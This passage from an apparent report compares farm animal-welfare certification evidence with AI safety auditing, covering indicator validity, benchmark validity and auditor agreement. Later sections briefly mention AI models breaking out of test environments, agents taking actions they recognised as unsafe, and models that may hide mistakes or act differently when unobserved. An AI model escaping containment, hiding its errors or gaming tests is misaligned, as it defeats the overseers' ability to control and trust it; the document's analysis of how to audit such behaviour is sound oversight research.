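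Scores still varied within each label, so a shopper who chose organic pork would have had better odds of buying from a farm with good welfare, but wouldn't have known how the pigs on a given farm fared. Producers with poor conditions may also have been less willing to take part, since participation was voluntary and 44 of the 150 producers the researchers approached agreed.

Organic dairy farms had a more limited advantage in *From theory to practice*, a study of alpine herds. Their cows walked better and had fewer skin injuries than cows on conventional farms, but did not differ significantly in body condition, cleanliness or how closely they let a person approach. Tuyttens, Lawrence and Mullan (2025), in *A framework for a comprehensive animal welfare label*, distinguish "potential" from "actual" welfare and propose labels that cover both. Access to pasture improves a cow's potential welfare,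 but an assessor has to examine her to find out whether her actual welfare is better.

The largest difference comes from *Beef Quality Assurance (BQA) certification* (McNichols, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), an American study of 611 culled dairy cows. The researchers observed the cows at a slaughter plant without knowing which farms they came from. Cows from uncertified farms had almost ten times the odds of severe lameness and more than four times the odds of being thin, compared with cows from certified farms. The plant recorded carcass damage in 18.4% of cows from uncertified farms and 5.6% of those from certified farms.

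Blind scoring is a strength because the evaluators could not favour certified farms. But the cows came from only 15 farms, nine of them certified, and the estimate for lameness is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 36. McNichols and colleagues did not control for other differences between the farms. The results may also reflect when farmers sold their cows. A farmer who sends a lame cow to slaughter early spares her some suffering, but the herd at home may have just as many lame cows as another farmer's.

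Unlike a British certificate, this one also doesn't require an assessor to inspect the farm. Farmers earn it by attending classroom and hands-on training sessions of about two hours each. If the training caused the difference in outcomes, some process measures may be very useful. But it is equally plausible that farmers who attend such courses were already more careful.

### What assessors wrote in 512 reports

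An assessor can pass a farm without recording much about its animals. Lin and colleagues examined the written comments in reports from three kinds of British dairy inspection: the 449 Red Tractor reports, 37 from the Soil Association, which certifies organic farms, and 26 from government "cross-compliance" inspections, which check that farmers who receive EU subsidies obey the law. They classed the comments as outcome-based or resource-based, and counted remarks on stockmanship as resource-based.

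| Inspection | Reports | Comments | Outcome-based share | Outcome-based comments on failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Tractor | 449 | 30,240 | 2.8% | 17 of 734 |
| Soil Association | 37 | 1,247 | About 25% | 8 of 20 |
| Government | 26 | 60 | 30% | 11 of 16 |

In the Red Tractor reports, 96.5% of the comments were resource-based, and 0.7% fitted neither class. When a Red Tractor assessor failed a farm on an item, the written reason almost never concerned the condition of an animal (last column of the table). Government inspectors wrote little unless they found a breach, but then they usually described its effect on the animals.

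The assessors' instructions explain part of the gap. Red Tractor's main aim is food safety, so many of its questions are about matters such as feed hygiene, which don't call for comments about cows. Soil Association assessors had similar backgrounds, but they were trained to score animals and used a form with instructions to check 20 cows for coughing, lameness, skin lesions, swollen hocks and thinness. Comments are also an imperfect record of what an assessor looked at, because someone who examined the whole herd and found nothing wrong might write only about the cubicles.

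Lin and colleagues then tested whether farms that failed an item had more welfare problems. They had both a Red Tractor report and a Soil Association report for 37 farms. They sorted these farms by whether the Red Tractor assessor had recorded any breach and whether the Soil Association assessor had seen any cow with one of the five problems.

| Red Tractor result | At least one affected cow | No affected cow | Total |
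|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| At least one breach | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Of the farms with no breach, 47% had affected cows, compared with 45% of the farms with a breach. Breaches of the Soil Association's own standard were no more informative. Ten of the 23 farms that met it in full had an affected cow, as did seven of the 14 that did not.

The test was too weak to show that compliance and welfare are unrelated. With 37 farms, the Red Tractor figures are compatible with a true difference of about 30 percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a strong relationship.

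The yes-or-no sorting also discarded most of the information. A farm with one swollen hock counted the same as one with several lame cows, and a missing document counted the same as an overcrowded shed. Comparing the number of affected cows with the number of serious welfare breaches would have been more sensitive.

The outcome scores were doubtful. The Soil Association assessors recorded lameness in only 1.8% of cows, whereas research cited by Lin and colleagues put it at about 24% on British organic farms. At that rate, an assessor who scored 20 cows at random would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one lame cow. Yet the assessors found no cow with any of the five problems on 20 of the 37 farms. Lin and colleagues suggest that assessors may have missed problems or chosen not to record them to avoid a confrontation with the farmer. If so, the test partly compared strict assessors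 with lenient ones. The count of comments is therefore the more reliable of the two findings, but it measures what assessors recorded rather than how the animals fared.

### Certified farms and the law

The best evidence for certification concerns compliance with animal welfare law. Defra, the British government's farming department, commissioned researchers at the University of Warwick to match the membership lists of 15 certification schemes with official inspections from 2003 to 2008. They reported their findings to Defra in *Does membership of a Farm Assurance Scheme affect compliance* and in a journal article, *Associations between membership of farm assurance and organic certification schemes* (KilBride, Mason and colleagues, 2012).

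Government inspectors gave each farm enterprise one of four grades. A meant full compliance with the law and the official welfare code, and B meant compliance with the law alone. C meant a breach of the law with no obvious suffering, and D meant evidence of unnecessary pain or distress. Inspectors gave a C or D in 27% of inspections. That figure overstates the problem on ordinary farms, because most visits followed a complaint or some other reason for suspicion.

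The researchers adjusted for the reason for the visit, the year, the country, the type of enterprise and the number of animals inspected. After adjustment, cattle farms in an assurance scheme had 0.53 times the odds of a C or D compared with farms not known to be certified, and organic cattle farms had 0.34 times the odds. Sheep and poultry farms in assurance schemes also did significantly better. The result for pigs was in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance in the full model.

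Inspections of randomly chosen subsidy claimants give the clearest comparison, because these farms were not selected on suspicion. Inspectors found a breach in 14 of 644 visits to assured farms (2.2%) and in 86 of 608 visits to farms not known to be certified (14.1%). The true gap may have been wider, because the second group included some certified farms. Some schemes did not take part, and Red Tractor's dairy scheme could supply membership lists only for 2007 and 2008.

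*Farm membership of voluntary welfare schemes* (Clark, Crump and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up study, covered 54,201 inspections from 2007 to 2013. Farms in an assurance scheme passed about 90% of the time, and other farms about 80%. The adjusted odds of failing were again a little over half as high for members as for non-members.

These studies are far larger than the comparisons of animals, but they mostly compare one process check with another. The government's inspectors look at twelve areas, including housing, equipment, space, staffing and record-keeping. A farmer who keeps one inspector's paperwork in order will probably do so for the next. In their report to Defra, the Warwick researchers ask anyone who quotes the results to say that compliance is greater, not that welfare is better. They give the example of two egg farms, one that cages its hens and one that doesn't, that could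 both receive an A.

Grade D comes closest to an outcome measure, since the inspector has to see signs of suffering. In Clark and colleagues' figures, members of assurance schemes received a C, which marks a breach without visible suffering, in 8.3% of inspections, compared with 17.9% for other farms. For grade D, the figures were 3.0% and 4.5%. Certified farms therefore received a C less than half as often as other farms, but a D only about a third less often. This would fit with certification being more closely tied to following rules than to the condition of animals. However, these are raw percentages, and the reasons for inspection differed between the groups, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

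### Who chooses to join

None of these comparisons shows that certification caused the difference. Farmers who already obey the law may be more likely to join a scheme, which would make certified farms look better even if the scheme changed nothing. *Animal welfare assessment protocol for quails reared for meat production* explains how this selection happens. The farmers in that study knew the assessment criteria in advance and entered voluntarily, so those who doubted they would pass had little reason to apply.

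Some of the British evidence fits this explanation. Clark and colleagues found that members of herd health schemes, in which farmers pay for disease tests, also had about half the odds of failing a welfare inspection. Those schemes do not check compliance with welfare rules, so the lower odds may be due to the kind of farmer who joins them. The odds were lower still for farms in two or three types of scheme, perhaps because each scheme helps or because the most committed farmers join several.

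Clark and colleagues found no association between breaking other subsidy rules, such as those on ear tags, and failing welfare inspections. This counts against the idea that farmers' conscientiousness explains everything, because less conscientious farmers should have done worse on both. They add that more than half of the matched farms had broken one of those other rules, so the measure may have been too crude to separate careful farmers from careless ones.

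Selection also affects the studies of animals. If better farmers tended to join Freedom Food, the certified farms in the 2003 comparison should have started with an advantage. Their worse lameness results are then stronger evidence against the scheme, unless the groups also differed in something else that causes lameness, such as housing.

According to the Warwick researchers' report, the way to separate the two explanations is to follow farms as they join and leave. If a farm improves after joining while similar farms outside do not, that is much better evidence than a single comparison. For British dairy farms, the closest available data come from Red Tractor's own visits after October 2013, when its assessors began scoring at least ten cows on each farm. Mullan and colleagues report that between the first and third years, estimated lameness fell from 10.0% to 7.9% and the share of dirty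 cows fell from 12.4% to 9.2%, while thin cows became slightly more common.

The fall began before some farms had their first scored visit. Mullan and colleagues, two of whom worked for Red Tractor, credit this to a two-year campaign that told farmers what was coming. But they had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that herds were improving anyway. They also think it likely that assessors recorded too few lame cows. Even if the scheme caused the whole improvement, the farms were already certified when it began, and the difference was that assessors now scored the cows.

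### What official and private inspectors find

Whether a farm counts as compliant also depends on who inspects it. *Non-Compliance and Follow-Up in Swedish Official and Private Animal Welfare Control* (Lundmark Hedman, Hultgren and colleagues, 2018) compared government inspections in one Swedish county with those of Arla, a dairy company that inspects its suppliers against its own standard. Between 2010 and 2013, the government inspected 458 farms and Arla inspected 472, including 328 farms that both inspected.

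Every farm in the study belonged to at least one private standard, yet government inspectors found a breach of the law in 58% of their cases (a case is an inspection and any follow-up). Officials chose many of the farms because of a complaint or a known risk, so 58% is not the share of all farms that break the law. The figure does show that private certification and legal breaches often coexist.

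Both kinds of inspector often found dirty cows, and both recorded at least one animal-based breach in 27% of cases. Otherwise their findings tended to differ. Government inspectors reported more overcrowding, poor floors, badly housed calves and cows with too little time at pasture. Arla's inspectors reported more dirty cowsheds, overgrown claws and problems with feed and water. Some of the difference is due to the written rules, because Arla's standard had fewer requirements about buildings, and some is due to emphasis. According to Arla's own statistics, breaches concerning cleanliness, body condition and claws more than doubled over ten years, after Arla changed its guidance and training but kept the same requirements.

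A compliant farm could also have many sick animals, because inspectors usually recorded a lame or ill cow as a breach only if the farmer had left her untreated. A herd with widespread lameness could pass if every lame cow was receiving care, much as some British herds pass a requirement for "no unmanaged welfare outcomes".

The two systems differed most in what happened after a breach.

| Cases with at least one breach | Government | Arla |
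|---|---|---|
| No follow-up at all | 27% | 2% |
| Follow-up visit to the farm | 44% | 28% |
| Follow-up on paper | 39% | 64% |
| Closed with every correction on record | 42% | 89% |
| Closed with a known problem unresolved | 30% | 0% |

Arla's 89% rests on weaker evidence than the government's lower figure. In a paper follow-up, an Arla farmer only signed a statement that the problem was gone, while the government asked for independent evidence, such as a photograph, a receipt or a vet's certificate. Arla's figure therefore partly measures how many farmers signed. The government's figure partly reflects limited staff, as inspectors sometimes closed a case to deal with more urgent ones or because they trusted the farmer to finish the work.

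Deadlines could also be poorly suited to the problem. Arla's inspectors set a number of days for each breach, while government inspectors often set no deadline or a single one for the whole case. With a single deadline, a farmer might have as long to trim overgrown claws as to rebuild a stable.

Finnish government inspection records show similar limits, though they include no private scheme for comparison. In *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Finnish Cattle and Pig Farms*, Väärikkälä, Hänninen and Nevas (2019) found breaches on 24.2% of 1,546 cattle farms and 27.9% of 362 pig farms. The most common breaches involved inputs, namely an inadequate lying area for cattle and a lack of enrichment material for pigs. The share of cattle farms with a breach ranged from 12% to 33% across regions, and Väärikkälä, Hänninen and Nevas suspect that inspectors in different regions interpreted the rules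 differently.

Sweden and Finland differ in their rules, in how they choose farms to inspect and in what their inspectors look for, so their totals do not show that Swedish farms are twice as bad. A compliance rate partly measures the inspection system, and anyone who compares AI developers by the number of requirements they meet will face the same difficulty.

### Compliance and outcomes in AI

The nearest AI equivalent to a compulsory certificate is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit produces an outcome measure, because the auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people from different groups.

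For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that they had published only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have been exempt, because the law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

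Nearly all the published audits showed ratios between groups above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences. The tools may have been fair, or the results may reflect selection of the kind seen on farms, if employers whose tools did badly decided that the law did not cover them. How informative the outcome measure was therefore depended on the process that determined which tools it covered.

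As in Sweden, the number of cases found depended heavily on who did the checking. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

Research on AI developers has mostly measured whether companies keep their promises, which is a process question. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on pledges they had made from 2023 onwards. The average score was about half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The scores rely on public information, so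 a company that scored zero had disclosed nothing that earned points, but its security may have been good. The study did not test whether companies with higher scores had safer models. The Freedom Food researchers compared the condition of cows on certified and uncertified farms, and no AI study has yet made an equivalent comparison.

We can learn from individual failures, such as the 2026 break-outs from test environments that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed before the White House accord. All three companies had published safety frameworks. These cases are enough to establish premise 1 if it means only that having such procedures does not guarantee a good outcome.

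Disclosed incidents cannot show how often procedures fail without a count of comparable tests that ended without an incident. They also cannot show whether safety frameworks reduce the risk, because there is no similar group of developers without them. A company that monitors its tests closely will discover and report more break-outs than one that does not, so a count of disclosed incidents could make the more careful developer look worse.

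An investigator also can't determine why a model broke out from the break-out alone. The company may have had no useful rules for containing models during tests, staff may not have followed sound rules, or the model may have got out even though they did. Good procedures failed only in the last case. The first case calls for better rules, and the second for an auditor who checks whether staff follow them. To distinguish these cases, an investigator needs the test plans, the access settings and the records of who approved them, all of which are process evidence.

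## Whether an indicator measures what it should

The comparisons of certified and uncertified farms relied on the assumption that a lameness score or a count of swollen hocks shows how cows are faring. This is an instance of Premise 2, that outcome indicators track what matters. An outcome measure can fail to do so as easily as a process measure can, and researchers in both fields have tested the premise.

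### Types of validity

The weakest kind of validity is face validity, which an indicator has if experts who look at it agree that it makes sense. Three other kinds need more evidence.

Content validity is how fully a set of indicators covers the important aspects of what it should measure. A count of lame cows has poor content validity as a measure of welfare because it leaves out hunger and fear.

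Criterion validity is the degree to which an indicator agrees with another measure that researchers already trust. Knierim and Winckler (2009), in *On-farm welfare assessment in cattle*, give the example of a study in which cows' gait scores were related to a separate sign of how easily they get about, namely how often they visited an automatic milking machine.

Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator behaves as theory predicts. If cows limp because they are in pain, relieving the pain should improve their walk. Winckler (2019), in *Assessing animal welfare at the farm level*, describes an experiment in which researchers numbed the feet of cows with claw injuries, and the cows' gait scores improved. (AI researchers often use "construct validity" more broadly, for the whole question of whether a test measures what its makers say it does.)

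### Cattle that bellow

Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designs equipment for slaughterhouses, took a similar approach to a simpler indicator, an assessor's count of the cattle that moo or bellow on the way to the stunning box. Grandin (2006) reports in *Progress and Challenges in Animal Handling and Slaughter in the U.S.* that 112 of the 1,125 cattle she watched in six commercial plants vocalised. In all but two cases she saw an aversive event, such as a jolt from an electric goad, a slip, a failed stunning shot or too much pressure from a restraining device.

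She also found that the score fell when a plant removed the cause. In one plant, 8% of cattle vocalised until staff put a light over a dark entrance, and then none did. In another, the figure fell from 23% to zero after staff reduced the pressure of a device that held the animals' heads. Like the anaesthetic experiment, this is evidence of construct validity, because a change in the animals' treatment moved the indicator in the expected direction.

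None of this shows that the 1,013 silent animals were well. EFSA recommends judging welfare indicators by their sensitivity and specificity, as doctors judge diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the share of affected animals that the test detects, and specificity is the share of unaffected animals that it correctly leaves out. Grandin's 110 matched cases out of 112 show how often a bellow had a visible cause, which is neither sensitivity nor specificity. Calculating sensitivity would also require the number of animals that suffered an aversive event in silence. If there were 110 such animals, vocalisation would have detected half of those affected, and if there were 440, a fifth.

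A high score is therefore strong evidence of bad handling, and stronger evidence than a low score is of good handling. EFSA points out that an insensitive indicator can still be useful for screening, especially if assessors record it repeatedly or on many animals. The worst plant in Grandin's survey, where 35% of cattle vocalised, needed attention regardless of how many other cattle suffered silently. Her scoring system also detects some of the bad handling that vocalisation misses, because assessors separately count falls, failed stuns and uses of the electric goad.

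### The case for animal-based measures

Knierim and Winckler, who took part in the research project behind the Welfare Quality protocol, agree with EFSA that the effects of housing and management on an animal are hard to predict. An animal-based measure reflects the combined effect of both.

EFSA adds that assessors can learn much from some animal-based measures about conditions they never saw. If a pig arrives at slaughter with an intact tail, nobody has docked it and no other pig has bitten it, which suggests the farm was well run.

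Most measures in the Welfare Quality protocol had little more than face validity. Knierim and Winckler wrote that experts accepted all of them, but that nobody had yet demonstrated criterion or construct validity for most, with lameness an exception. Ten years later, Winckler still described the evidence as variable. Skin lesions are easy to see, but it was unclear how much a callus, a slight swelling or an open wound each reduces welfare, so the protocol's designers had to rely on expert judgement.

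Knierim and Winckler discuss social licking as a measure that may be valid for an individual cow but misleading for a herd. A cow often half-closes her eyes while another licks her, and a few small studies suggest that being licked calms her. In their team's unpublished data from 43 farms, however, cows tethered in stalls licked one another 1.10 times per animal per hour, compared with 0.31 times for cows that could move around. In a small pilot experiment, cows also licked more when they had less space. Licking may relieve tension or boredom, in which case a high count could be a sign of poor conditions.

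Avoidance distance is how close a stranger can get to a cow before she moves away, and it should indicate whether cows trust people. Critics pointed out that the result seemed to change with the assessor's clothing and the exact place of the test, and that it only moderately predicted how cows reacted to people elsewhere, such as during milking.

An accurate measurement can also fail to support the conclusion an auditor draws from it. A cow that limps on the day of the visit may have a bruise that will heal in days or an ulcer that has hurt for months. Her gait score is good evidence that she is in pain today, but an auditor needs more evidence to conclude that cows on the farm live well. Winckler notes that an average number of fights per cow can hide one animal that the others constantly attack.

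### Quick substitutes on 60 Dutch farms

Animal-based measures are also slow. Knierim and Winckler estimated that the Welfare Quality protocol takes 5.6 hours for a herd of 60 dairy cows, of which the questions about housing and management take only 15 minutes. Researchers at Utrecht University therefore tested whether quick measurements of the surroundings could replace the slow observations of animals (van Eerdenburg, Di Giacinto and colleagues, 2021, *A New, Practical Animal Welfare Assessment for Dairy Farmers*). They applied the full protocol to 60 farms that local vets had rated good, average or bad in equal numbers.

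The table lists three of the replacements they adopted. The r² value is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other.

| Slow observation | Replacement | r² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows that bump into the stall dividers | Width of the stall | 0.63 | below 0.03 |
| Time a cow takes to lie down | Diagonal length of the stall | 0.24 | below 0.06 |
| Social behaviour | Share of cows that keep 50 to 100 cm from a person | 0.83 | 0.11 |

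Stall width is a plausible substitute, because a cow in a narrow stall has less room to avoid the dividers. The diagonal is a poor substitute, because it leaves three-quarters of the variation in lying-down time unexplained. The third replacement uses the cows' wariness of people, rather than a measure of their surroundings, as a proxy for how they treat one another.

The p-values also look too high for a study of 60 farms. Correlations this strong would normally have p-values far below 0.001, so the calculations probably used far fewer farms.

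The researchers continued to score the cows for lameness, skin lesions, body condition and cleanliness. Their new protocol, the Welfare Monitor, takes about an hour and a half on a farm with 100 cows. The study therefore supports replacing observations of the animal where the building has a clear physical link to the problem, but not in general. Its standard of comparison, the Welfare Quality protocol, itself had mostly face validity.

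Over the next two years, the farmers received advice and made many improvements, and the average total score rose from 160 to 207 out of 400. The average health score, which covers lameness, injuries and disease, went from 43 to 42. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded that the cows had become healthier.

### Nine protocols and a stress hormone

A second Utrecht study, *The Relation between Hair-Cortisol Concentration and Various Welfare Assessments* (Van Eerdenburg, Hof and colleagues, 2021), compared nine ways of assessing dairy welfare with the level of cortisol in cows' hair. Cows release this hormone under stress and some of it ends up in their hair, so a few centimetres of hair should reflect about three months of stress. The researchers took samples from about ten cows on each of 58 farms. If the protocols and the hormone are both valid measures of welfare, cows on farms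 with better welfare scores should have less cortisol in their hair.

Better overall scores were not significantly correlated with lower cortisol for any protocol. For two protocols, a modified version of Welfare Quality (0.43) and the new Welfare Monitor (0.46), better scores were significantly correlated with higher cortisol. The local vets' informal rating of each farm came closest to the expected result (−0.28), but that correlation was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

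The protocols also disagreed with one another. Apart from an index of standing cows, they fell into two groups. Welfare Quality and two protocols derived from it correlated positively with each other, as did the other five, which also agreed with the vets' rating. Of the 15 pairings across the two groups, none had a significant positive correlation and two had negative ones. One of the five, a welfare index weighted by expert opinion, used the same observations as Welfare Quality. Two protocols can therefore use the same observations and rank the farms differently, because their designers disagreed about what matters most.

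Van Eerdenburg and colleagues concluded that either the protocols or hair cortisol might be invalid. There are reasons to doubt the cortisol measurements. Half the samples waited about a year for analysis and lost some of the hormone, and pregnancy and social rank also affect cortisol levels. Levels were much higher on farms that gave cows access to pasture, but this is hard to interpret as a sign that pasture is bad for cows, especially as the researchers took the samples at the end of the winter indoors. The study cannot settle which measure failed, because testing criterion validity requires a measure that people already trust, and there isn't one for a cow's overall welfare.

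### A consistent score that left out disease

A score made up mostly of process measures can look scientifically sound and still provide little information about the animals. *Validation of an Animal Needs Index for cattle using Test Theory* (Herva, Peltoniemi and Virtala, 2009) examined an index that Atria, a Finnish meat company where Herva worked, used to rate beef farms. Company advisers scored 237 farms on the index's 43 items, which covered housing, management, feeding and health.

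Test theory comes from psychology and education, where researchers use many questions to estimate something they cannot observe directly, such as mathematical ability. A good item should rise and fall with the rest of the test. Herva and colleagues therefore correlated each item with the total of all the others, and kept those that correlated at 0.2 or more. They measured the consistency of the result with Cronbach's alpha:

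α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items / variance of the total score)

N is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of their separate variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items move together, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha comes to 1. The full index had an alpha of 0.82 and the shortened one 0.87, which researchers usually consider very good.

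Only 18 items remained, and 17 of them covered things such as space, flooring, bedding, air and outdoor access. The other, foot and leg injuries, was the only animal-based item left. Skin condition, other diseases and the relationship between animals and people were dropped because almost every farm had full marks on them and they barely correlated with the rest. Perhaps nearly all the bulls were healthy and tame, or perhaps the advisers marked generously. Either way, selecting items for consistency had shifted the index towards measuring the quality of the barn. Herva and colleagues called the content validity of the shortened index "only reasonable".

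They then compared the index with what happened to more than 12,000 bulls. The full index had a correlation of 0.19 with daily growth, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation. Even this may slightly overstate the relationship, because the index included the farm's earlier growth rate. Mortality was 1.7% on the farms with the best scores on the shortened index and 2.6% on those with the worst. It was also 2.6% on farms two bands above the worst, and the smaller groups of animals on the lowest-scoring farms may explain why mortality there was no higher. The index appears to give some information about welfare when averaged over thousands of animals, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the animals on a single farm are well.

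### Faults in AI benchmarks

The nearest AI equivalent to a welfare protocol is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring a model's answers. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Nearly all the benchmarks had a weakness in at least one area.

About a fifth of the benchmarks did not define what they were measuring. Of the definitions the others gave, 48% were contested, a common problem with alignment benchmarks, which target qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half presented any evidence of construct validity.

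Safety benchmarks also have problems with content validity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most (79%) relied mainly or only on pass rates, and just 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, so the others could count a rude joke the same as instructions for a weapon.

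Yu and colleagues also show that a test result must be combined with other information to estimate how a model behaves in use. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also more than a hundred times as common in real conversations. By their formula, the model would comply with a request about self-harm roughly once in 90,000 queries, and with one for sexual content roughly once in 110. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which does not match its inputs.) Neither figure accounts for severity, or for attackers who change their approach after a refusal.

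### Same answers, different scores

Two recent experiments tested benchmarks directly, going further than reviews of how they were built. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each benchmark has its own requests and its own scorer, an AI model with instructions for deciding whether an answer is unsafe. They gave all the requests to 13 open models and had every scorer judge every answer.

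On one set of requests, the benchmark's own scorer classified 97% of the answers as unsafe, while the other four scorers classified between 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe. The benchmark's scorer counted almost any reply as a failure, whereas the strictest scorer counted only replies with specific harmful details. Each may have applied its rule consistently, but they were measuring different things under the same name. An auditor who reports "the rate of unsafe answers" therefore has to state what the scorer counted as unsafe.

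The choice of scorer and requests had less effect on the rankings of the safest and least safe models. The safest model stayed near the top in every combination, and two models whose safety training had been removed stayed near the bottom. Models in the middle moved more, and one adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. A benchmark may therefore be good enough to identify a very unsafe model, but not to decide which of two ordinary models is safer.

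Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether different benchmarks for the same kind of harm ranked the models similarly. At a minimum, two tests of fraud should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of hate speech. This was true in only four of ten categories. Agreement was good for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but poor for privacy, political campaigning and hate. The results are exploratory because the study covered only 13 models.

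Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, usually ranked the models in a similar order, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were frequently close to zero or negative. The format of a test, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by an AI model, was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the concept was.

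One widely used measure of bias appears to measure reasoning instead. In a typical question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' scores on this measure correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise the score by improving a model's reasoning without making it fairer.

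The pattern resembles the two groups of Dutch welfare protocols and has the same two possible explanations: the benchmarks may be poor measures, or "safety" may cover several things that do not vary together. Desai and colleagues warn against reading weak correlations as proof that a measure is badly constructed. The practical consequence for an auditor is much the same either way, because a good result on one test of refusal is not evidence of a good result on another.

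### Capability, safeguards and dispositions

Auditors use tests of AI models to support three kinds of claim. A capability test should show what a model can do, a safeguard test should show how well the protections around the model prevent misuse, and a disposition test should show what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it reports or hides a mistake.

| Test | What a bad result establishes | What a good result leaves open |
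|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do this dangerous task | Better instructions, tools or more effort by the model might have led to success |
| Safeguard | This method of attack works | Other methods may work |
| Disposition | The model sometimes behaves this way | It may behave differently in other situations, or when it does not suspect a test |

In all three, as with bellowing cattle, a bad result is more informative than a good one, but the three differ in how much one can trust a good result.

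Capability tests have the firmest basis. If a model writes attack code, the tester can run the code to see whether it works, so scoring is rarely disputed. The main weakness is that performance on the test may not match performance on the real task. A model that answers exam questions about viruses may be unable to guide someone through laboratory work, and a model that fails a simplified hacking exercise may succeed with better tools. Testers can narrow this gap by using complete, realistic tasks and trying hard to bring out the model's best performance.

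The result of a safeguard test depends on the attacker as well as the model, so the test is more valid if the testers have the skill, time and persistence of the attackers the developer is worried about. The scorer also needs to check whether an answer would have helped someone, since a model can agree to a harmful request and then produce something useless.

Disposition tests are the hardest to validate, because the tester has to create a situation in which the model would behave as it does in ordinary use. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 of 40 benchmarks for the behaviour of AI agents ran in a sandbox, an artificial environment cut off from real systems. In several of these benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Asking a model what it ought to do is therefore a poor test of how it will act, although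 it may be a good test of its knowledge.

Researchers could validate tests of safeguards and dispositions as the anaesthetic experiment validated gait scores, by changing the underlying condition and checking whether the measure changes too. They could weaken a safeguard, or train a model to hide its mistakes, and see whether testers who did not know about the change detected it. The share of planted faults that the testers found would estimate sensitivity, the quantity missing from the vocalisation study. Researchers could also compare test results with behaviour monitored during use, which would provide evidence of criterion validity.

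### What would validate a safety framework

The benchmark studies are about tests of models, so they provide no evidence on whether a process indicator, such as having a safety framework, predicts fewer failures. The indicator has face validity, since a company that has decided in advance what to test and when to stop seems less likely to release a dangerous model. Most welfare measures had about the same level of support in 2009.

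Developers with and without a framework cannot be compared on the same independent tests, because there is no similar group without one. The Finnish researchers had the same difficulty with items on which almost every farm had full marks. Adding more items of the same kind would not solve the problem. A score combining a framework, a safety team, a board committee and a written incident plan might have an excellent Cronbach's alpha, because large companies tend to have all four, but mainly measure company size.

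More specific process measures would be easier to validate. An auditor could compare many releases or test runs within one company, some where staff completed every required check and others where they skipped some. If more failures followed when staff skipped checks, the record of completed checks would have some criterion validity. However, staff might skip checks mostly when they are in a hurry, and the hurry itself could cause failures. A stronger design would follow Grandin's example with the light at the dark entrance, changing one procedure and measuring the same outcome before and after. A company could introduce a new rule for containing models during tests and stage the same set of break-out attempts under the old rule and the new one.

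Some process measures may need very little validation, as with checking the water supply to assess the risk of thirst. A model on a computer with no physical or wireless connection to a network cannot enter another company's systems over the internet, so an auditor who confirms that there is no connection has definite evidence about that risk. A written policy that staff should isolate test computers is much weaker evidence, because its value depends on whether staff follow it.

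## Agreement and bias among auditors

Premise 3 is that different auditors would record the same outcome. If they wouldn't, even a valid indicator is of little use. Welfare scientists test this premise by asking several assessors to score the same animals independently, and they call the level of agreement "inter-observer reliability".

Two assessors can agree and still be wrong, for example if they both overlook lameness. Agreement between assessors therefore doesn't rule out a shared bias, which could come from what they expect to see or from who pays them.

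### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two assessors give the same score. Its weakness is that two assessors will often agree by chance, especially when nearly everything passes. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the assessors agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance if each had assigned passes at random while keeping the same overall pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

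Suppose two auditors check the same 100 items and agree on 94 of them. The table gives two ways this could happen.

| Case | Both pass | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are rare | 94 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.9418 | −0.03 |
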